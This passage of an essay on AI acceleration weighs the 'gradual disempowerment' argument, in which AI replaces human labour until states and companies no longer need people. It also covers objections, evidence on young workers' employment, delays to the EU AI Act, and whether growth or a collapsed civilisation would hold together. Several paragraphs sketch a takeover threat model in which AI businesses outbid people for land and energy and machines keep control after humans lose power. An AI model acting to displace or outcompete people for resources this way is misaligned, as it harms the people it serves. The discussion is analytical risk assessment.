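Society could also fail people while the economy kept growing. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues think governments and companies serve people as well as they do partly because of votes and consumer choices, but more because these institutions need people. Pay for work has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and workers spend their pay on what companies sell. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and their need for skilled workers and willing armies pushed many of them to build schools and extend the vote.

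AI could remove this need gradually, without anyone planning it, as competition pushes companies to replace their staff. As wages shrink, the state collects more of its taxes from AI profits and has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Once machines can fight, the state also stops needing soldiers who are willing to obey, which is why Buterin fears lasting tyranny. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can ignore public opinion.

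The obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would keep people fed but leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Culture could also lose a safeguard against destructive ideologies. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but machines could keep spreading one that was fatal to its believers.

In the milder version of this future, people are rich but have little influence over anything. In the worse version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, which could lead to human extinction. GDP might rise throughout, and someone who measured progress by energy use, as Beff does, might not notice the problem.

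Speed matters to only part of this argument. If AI advances quickly, people have less time to learn to recognise AI propaganda, and regulators fall further behind. But companies would have the same reasons to replace workers even if the change took a century. Slowing down would help only if people used the time to secure part ownership of the machines or some lasting control over them.

### Would people let it happen?

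The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would lose their wages but keep their property. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest for them. If they do earn money, governments can tax it. The post therefore expects a small group of people to end up with most of the power, which would be bad but would not disempower humanity as a whole. It assumes AI is aligned, meaning it reliably does what people intend. The post's guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

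The distinction would be little comfort to most people. The poorer half of American households own only about 2.5% of household wealth, according to Federal Reserve figures. Property is also safe only while the state protects it. Someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, but in an economy without wages they would have nothing to fall back on.

In oil states, the political effect of sudden wealth seems to depend on whether democracy came first. Norway was already an established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is one. The Gulf monarchies pay their citizens generous benefits but give them little say in government. Countries that secure political rights before AI wealth arrives may do better than those that wait.

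Another objection is that presidents and the heads of AI companies would be unlikely to let their own power slip away, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them. Defenders of the theory answer that leaders can keep their titles after losing their power. Britain's tax office, for example, works in the name of the king, who has practically no say in what it does. But this example supports the theory less than it seems to, because English kings did notice that they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over his powers and was executed.

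Even ordinary citizens should be able to correct a gradual problem as it appears, since states can regulate companies and voters can replace governments. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* accepts that each of these corrections is reasonable on its own, but replies that every institution would be losing its need for people at the same time. The dispute is about whether people would act in time. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so people would have to act while they still had that leverage, and the damage might not yet look serious enough to make them do so.

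Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would resist a gradual loss of control to AI. He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He points out that beliefs can have large effects even when they are false. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may revolt before it is able to. He calls such a break, caused by the expectation of advanced AI, a "social singularity". The possibility of such a break makes a quiet loss of control less likely, but it should alarm accelerationists, because the conflict could also interrupt progress.

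### How fast are workers and laws adjusting?

The best-known evidence of strain concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how well suited their tasks are to AI language models. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a gap of 15% in July 2025.

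The change came mainly from companies hiring fewer beginners, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so there was no sign of AI destroying jobs across the whole economy.

Other economists blame remote work for the fall in early-career hiring. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home, where beginners may be harder to train. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tries to separate the two causes using data on 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Measured alone, exposure to AI predicts a fall in early-career hiring. When the analysis includes both factors, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

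Joshua Mask's research, described in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026), found lower earnings for new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI. The timing also weakens the AI explanation, since junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, according to the Harvard economist David Deming in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

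Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains in their data after they account for remote work. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, and doesn't appear where people use AI mainly as an aid. But they concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll sample. They also don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar declines in hiring in the United States and Britain.

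Whatever the cause, a weak market for beginners is much less serious than social breakdown. But the figures give an idea of how slowly people can adjust. A student who started a four-year degree in the autumn of 2022 chose a subject before ChatGPT existed and graduated in 2026. If AI improved several times faster, a choice of career could be out of date before the end of the first year.

Law has moved even more slowly. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, when the best-known language model was GPT-3. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models. The act became law in 2024. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. In July 2026 an amendment postponed them to December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal, and to August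 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

An accelerationist could call the postponement a sensible correction, since the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Bans on a few uses of AI did take effect in February 2025. But the duties meant to protect job applicants will take effect well after employers began using the software.

Legislatures can act quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, Congress passed a relief package of more than $2 trillion two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over covid-19. But that emergency was obvious, and Congress mostly had to send out money. Deciding who is liable when an AI agent breaks into a company's computers is harder, and no deadline forces anyone to do it.

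### Does growth hold societies together?

Accelerationists can reply that slow growth is what tears societies apart. The best evidence for this is in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), by the economist Benjamin Friedman. He argues that people judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with other people. When most of them are better off than they used to be, they worry less about their rank and are more willing to let others get ahead. When their incomes stagnate, they can feel they are doing well only by comparison with others, and they resent immigrants, minorities and anyone else who seems to be gaining on them.

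Friedman found this pattern in much of American history. Congress passed the great civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 during a long boom, while many of the southern laws segregating black Americans date from the hard times of the late nineteenth century. He found similar patterns in Britain, in France and in Germany, where economic crisis helped bring Hitler to power. Friedman acknowledges that the Great Depression in the United States is an exception. Incomes collapsed, but Americans responded with the New Deal and became, on the whole, more willing to help one another.

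Peter Thiel and Tyler Cowen also argue that political compromise is much harder without economic growth, because a government can then give one group more only by taking from another. Suppose a region's share of national income falls by 1% a year. If the economy grows by 2% a year, people there still get about 1% richer every year. Without growth, they get 1% poorer and have good reason to fight over their share.

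Friedman's argument against stagnation is strong, but it requires only steady growth that reaches most people, which a country could have without accelerating anything.

Growth doesn't always reach most people. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12%. In those years machine-breakers attacked textile mills, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to stop them. Output per worker grew by only about 0.6% a year, so even slow growth can leave workers behind for decades while it changes how they earn a living.

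The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1963 that rapid growth can be destabilising. It moves people away from their families and villages, makes some suddenly rich, and can leave many others poorer even as average income rises. Iran's economy grew very fast for more than a decade before the revolution of 1979. But South Korea also grew very fast and became a democracy in 1987, and China grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades without a revolution or a transition to democracy. Countries can evidently survive growth of about 10% a year, at least when they are catching up with richer ones and can see from them roughly what to expect.

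Nobody has lived through growth of 30% a year, the figure in Growiec and Prettner's main example of what AI might do. At that rate the economy would almost quadruple during a five-year parliament, whereas at 2% it would grow by about a tenth. If most people shared in the gains, Friedman's theory suggests that they might become very generous. If AI had taken their jobs, many would be worse off than before while the owners of AI became hundreds of times richer, and his theory predicts resentment. We can't tell from his evidence which of these would happen, because it comes from economies in which people earned most of their income by working.

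### Would a collapsed civilisation recover?

In the worst case raised by this objection, fast change causes a collapse, perhaps through war or a breakdown of trade, and civilisation never regains its technology. Bostrom counts an unrecovered collapse as a form of permanent stagnation. The less likely recovery is, the more this possibility adds to the case against speed.

Researchers who have studied whether humanity would recover from a collapse are mostly optimistic. Luisa Rodriguez concluded in 2020 that survivors would probably not die out in the following decades, even if a disaster left only about 800,000 people. In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill also considers recovery likely. Survivors would inherit libraries, tools, scrap metal and crops that took their ancestors thousands of years to breed. Farming began independently in several places, which suggests that people can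 rediscover at least farming without books.

Past disasters give some support to this view. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, but kingdoms and universities survived it. Recovery can take centuries, however. Rome had about a million inhabitants at its height and shrank to some tens of thousands, and no other European city reached a million until London in about 1800. Europeans could also turn to Byzantine and Arab scholars to relearn much of what they had lost, whereas after a worldwide collapse there would be no neighbours to learn from.

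Regrowing the population could by itself cause a long delay. If 1% of today's population survived and then grew by 1% a year, it would take about 460 years to return to eight billion. At 0.1% a year, which is closer to the preindustrial rate, it would take about 4,600 years.

Fuel is a more serious worry. Britain industrialised with coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. MacAskill considers this a good reason to leave some coal in the ground. The science writer Lewis Dartnell has suggested that a new civilisation could use charcoal and water power instead. Brazil already makes some of its iron with charcoal, but nobody knows whether charcoal could fuel a whole industrial revolution.

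A civilisation that recovered would also have to face the same dangers again, like the world sent back to 1924 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example. Suppose it has a 90% chance of recovering from a collapse and then repeats a century with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. Its chance of getting back to where it was is about 81%, so a collapse reduces its prospects by nearly a fifth. The ten-year leap in their worked example raises the chance of surviving for ever by only about 1.1%. On these invented figures, the leap would do more harm than good if it also raised the risk of collapse by more than about 6 percentage points.

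The research on recovery assumes that survivors would have the planet to themselves, as they would after a war or a pandemic. That assumption would not hold after the kind of loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which they consider practically irreversible. The machines would still be running, and people who wanted to rebuild would first have to get land and energy back from them.
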